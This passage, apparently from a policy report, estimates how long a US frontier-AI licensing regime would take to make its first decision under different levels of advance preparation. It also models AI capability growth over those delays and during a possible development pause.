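| Preparation | Drafting | Passage | Implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
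| Nothing | 6 months | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Pre-drafted bill, ordinary passage | 0 | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Pre-drafted bill, passed in days | 0 | Days | 18 months | About 18 months |
| Dormant power, no regulations or staff | 0 | 0 | 18 months | 18 months |
| Dormant power with draft regulations, money, staff and tests | 0 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months |

In the last row, officials need three months to finish the regulations and three to decide the first application. If the dormant statute had let them issue final regulations in advance, the total would be three months.

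On these figures, a government can avoid nearly all of the delay between deciding to act and having law in force, either with a bill that passes in days or with a dormant power that an official invokes at once. But that delay is only 12 of the 30 months until the first sound decision. An unstaffed dormant power saves no more time than a ready bill that Congress passes quickly, although it is less vulnerable to Congress changing its mind. To save most of the 30 months, the government also has to prepare the agency.

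The ready bill could also save much less time. If Congress argued over it for ten months, as it did over atomic energy, the total delay would be 28 months, only two fewer than with no preparation.

### Which input matters most

The total number of months, T, is

T = D + P + max(R, F + H + E) + A

where D is drafting, P is passage, R is regulations, F is funding, H is hiring, E is building the evaluations and A is deciding the first application. The formula uses the larger of R and F + H + E because the two run side by side and the authority needs both. With the figures above, F + H + E is 15 months and R is 12.

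The next table halves and doubles each input in turn, starting from the 30 months with nothing prepared:

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 6 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| Passage | 6 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| Regulations | 12 months | 30 months | 39 months |
| Funding | 3 months | 28.5 months | 33 months |
| Hiring | 6 months | 27 months | 36 months |
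| Evaluations | 6 months | 27 months | 36 months |
| First application | 3 months | 28.5 months | 33 months |

The authority has to prepare its regulations alongside its staff and tests to save much time. Late regulations can cause the longest delay, but finishing them early saves nothing if the authority is still waiting for staff and tests. If the money, staff and tests were ready on the first day but the regulations still took 12 months, the authority would make its first decision at month 15 instead of month 18, a saving of only three months.

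A deadline in the statute would also remove only part of the delay. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days for each set of regulations. If a licensing law did the same and the agency complied, R would fall to six months, but the total delay would still be 30 months.

The time needed for regulations also has the widest plausible range. A ready text has taken anything from a day to ten months to pass, but the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition after four years. If licensing rules took that long, the first decision would come after 51 months even if the statute passed overnight, and hiring evaluators sooner would not change that. Congress can reduce this risk by adopting the exemptions Mark and Scher recommend and settling the hardest definitions in the statute.

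### What officials can prepare besides the statute

Much of the work after enactment can start earlier, and some of it needs no new law:

| Preparation | Does it need legislation? | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Draft regulations | Not to write them, but to issue them | Evidence for each criterion |
| Provisional licences for existing developers | Yes | An examination of the model |
| Evaluators on loan | Usually not, if they already work for the government | Permanent staff who can defend a decision in court |
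| Standby contracts | Usually not, but they cost money | The official's own judgment of the results |
| Reserve fund | Yes, an appropriation | The time it takes to recruit and train people |
| Rehearsals | No, if developers volunteer | Disputed evidence and real appeals |

Officials can draft some regulations much sooner than others. The Institute for Security and Technology considers disclosure rules the most ready, because developers' published safety frameworks, California's law and the European Union's code of practice already provide templates. Officials cannot yet write a sensible pass mark for loss of control, because there is no agreement on how to measure it. The agency could publish the finished parts now for objections, then revise them. Congress could then let these comments count towards the formal procedure, which might leave only about three months of work. Britain used its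 years of drafting in this way and had regulations ready to issue within days in 1939.

Provisional licences deal with the models that people are already using when the law starts. Suppose five frontier developers have 30 models in use between them, and each developer releases three new ones a year. Four evaluation teams that each need three months per model can make 16 decisions a year. Fifteen of these would go to new models, leaving one for the 30 old models, so the backlog would take 30 years to clear. Ten teams could make 40 decisions a year and would clear it in a little over a year. (All these figures are invented, apart from the number of developers, which is the institute's rough count.)

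A provisional licence would let a developer keep its existing models running during that year, as long as it reported incidents and admitted inspectors. The evaluators could then start with the new models, which are likely to be more dangerous. But an unsafe old model would get a licence without anyone examining it, so the authority would still need emergency orders. The provisional licences should also expire on a set date, because a busy authority could otherwise leave them in place indefinitely.

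The government already employs experts on weapons and hacking in its laboratories and intelligence agencies. But the Institute for Security and Technology notes that agencies lack workable arrangements for the clearances and data-sharing these experts would need to help evaluate AI models. Officials could make those arrangements in advance. CAISI could keep a list of 40 people who have the right clearances and whose employers have agreed to release them within a week. Developers' own staff know frontier models best, but someone on loan from one developer should not evaluate a rival's model.

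The institute thinks that because there are so few frontier developers, government evaluators could start sooner than a private assessment industry, which does not yet exist. The evaluators could buy any testing capacity they lack through standby contracts. For example, a biology laboratory could promise, for a yearly fee, to start testing a model within ten days of a call.

Money is harder to arrange. According to Roll Call, the Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI only for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, on top of fees from licensing verifiers, and would let it pay technical experts more. It would also end CAISI's authorities three years after enactment. That could work for a law that starts immediately, though an agency that needed 18 months to make its first decision would use up half the term. In a standby law, if an official invoked the licensing power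 after two years, it would expire six months before the agency was ready. The three years should run from the day an official invokes the power. Congress could also appropriate a reserve now and allow the agency to spend it only from that day, so the agency would not have to wait for the next funding bill.

Rehearsals would replace guesses in the formula with measurements. If CAISI ran a practice application on a new model and it took seven months instead of three, officials could find out what caused the extra four months. They might learn that the tests took five weeks and negotiating access to the model took up the rest, a delay that a clause in the statute could fix.

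Officials also need to check whether they may use the evidence they collect early. The AI Incident Reporting Act bars any government from using a developer's reports "to regulate" that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The Act makes an exception for responding to a risk to public safety or national security. A licensing authority might argue that this exception covers refusing to license a dangerous model, but the developer would argue that it doesn't. If Congress wants officials to use these reports to prepare for licensing, it should say so in the reporting law, although developers might then report less.

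Together, these preparations could cut the delay from 18 months to about six. They would go out of date without upkeep, and the tests would be the hardest part to keep current.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. A task's length is how long skilled people need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

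If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows over m months by a factor of

2^(m / 3.6)

For 18 months this is 2⁵, or 32. The totals from the timelines above give these results, starting from 27 hours:

| Delay | Doublings | Growth | Length of task at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours, or six working days |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 86 hours, or about two working weeks |
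| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work |
| 24 months | 6.7 | About 100 times | Well over a year of full-time work |
| 30 months | 8.3 | About 320 times | About four years of full-time work |

Having the text ready removes the 12 months of drafting and passage, which cuts the growth about tenfold, from 320 times to 32. But the models the authority finally judged could still do work far beyond anything its evaluators had seen when Congress voted.

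A model with a 32 times longer horizon is not 32 times as dangerous, and some dangers may barely depend on the horizon, since a model might explain how to grow a virus in one short answer. The measure also counts a task as within reach when the model fails half the time. That success rate would be poor for a company's accountant but quite good for a criminal who can try again. Models do best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much of the world's work can't be checked that way.

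The trend may not continue. If the doubling time were twice as long, growth over 18 months would be 5.7-fold instead of 32-fold, which would still be a big change for an authority to handle in its first application. Progress could also speed up, since AI companies increasingly use their models for research.

The trend limits how far ahead an agency can prepare its tests, because a test stops being useful for comparing models once they all pass it. If CAISI built a set of tasks eight times longer than today's models can manage, models could do them after three doublings, or about 11 months. For a set to stay hard for 18 months, its tasks would have to take a skilled person about 860 hours, and CAISI would have to pay people to spend five months on each task to find out how long it takes.

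An agency therefore cannot build its tests once and store them, as Britain stored its regulations. It has to retain the people who build the tests and pay them to keep producing replacements, even if nobody ever invokes the power. For the same reason, the statute and its regulations should specify how the agency chooses its tests but not include the tests, so that it can replace an easy test in a week without a new rulemaking.

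### The same work during a pause

A pause would hold the models under review roughly still, but it would not make the agency recruit or write rules any faster. The comparison below assumes that the pause starts on the day the law takes effect and ends when the authority can make its first decision:

| Preparation | Growth in task length if development continues | Growth with a pause | Length of the pause |
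|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 320 times | About 10 times | 18 months |
| Pre-drafted bill, passed in days | 32 times | Almost none | 18 months |
| Dormant power with staff and draft regulations | About 3 times | Almost none | 6 months |

A pause cannot stop progress during the year before Congress enacts it, so the first row still shows tenfold growth. People who want a pause therefore have as much reason as anyone to have draft legislation ready.

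They also have a reason to care about staff and regulations, which determine how long the pause has to last. If a pause cost the economy $10 billion a month (an invented figure), cutting it from 18 months to six would save $120 billion, far more than the $500 million that five years of preparation cost in the earlier example. A shorter pause is also easier to defend in Congress and gives developers less reason to move their work abroad.

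A pause would also shorten the queue. With no new models to examine, the four evaluation teams in the earlier example could work through all 30 existing models in just under two years, instead of 30 years. The authority would get practice on real decisions, since refusing to renew a provisional licence would matter to the developer.

How much models advance during a pause depends on what the pause forbids. If it only stopped releases, developers could keep training new models and using them internally. After 18 months the authority would receive applications for models five doublings ahead of the ones it had been studying, so the pause would have protected the public in the meantime but done little to help the evaluators. A ban on training would come closer to freezing the models. Even then, developers could give existing models more computing power or better tools, and their researchers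 could keep inventing training methods on a small scale.

Emergency orders could not easily replace a general pause. Under the FRONTIER Act, halting five developers for 18 months would take 35 orders and renewals, because each developer would need one provisional order and six 90-day terms. Every final order and renewal would need a written finding based on current facts. The evaluators who should be building the licensing system would spend much of the 18 months supplying the evidence. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast a company's models improve would work better, but only if Congress let it take effect early instead of after 18 months.

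The end of a pause would need planning too. If every developer could apply on the same day, the authority would have only four teams to assess five applications. The developers would also have had 18 months to buy chips and collect research ideas, so their first new models might improve on earlier ones by much more than usual. The authority could lift the pause in stages, for example by first allowing training runs only slightly larger than the last ones before the pause. The new models would then be only a little more capable than those it had already tested, and it could correct its tests before allowing larger runs.
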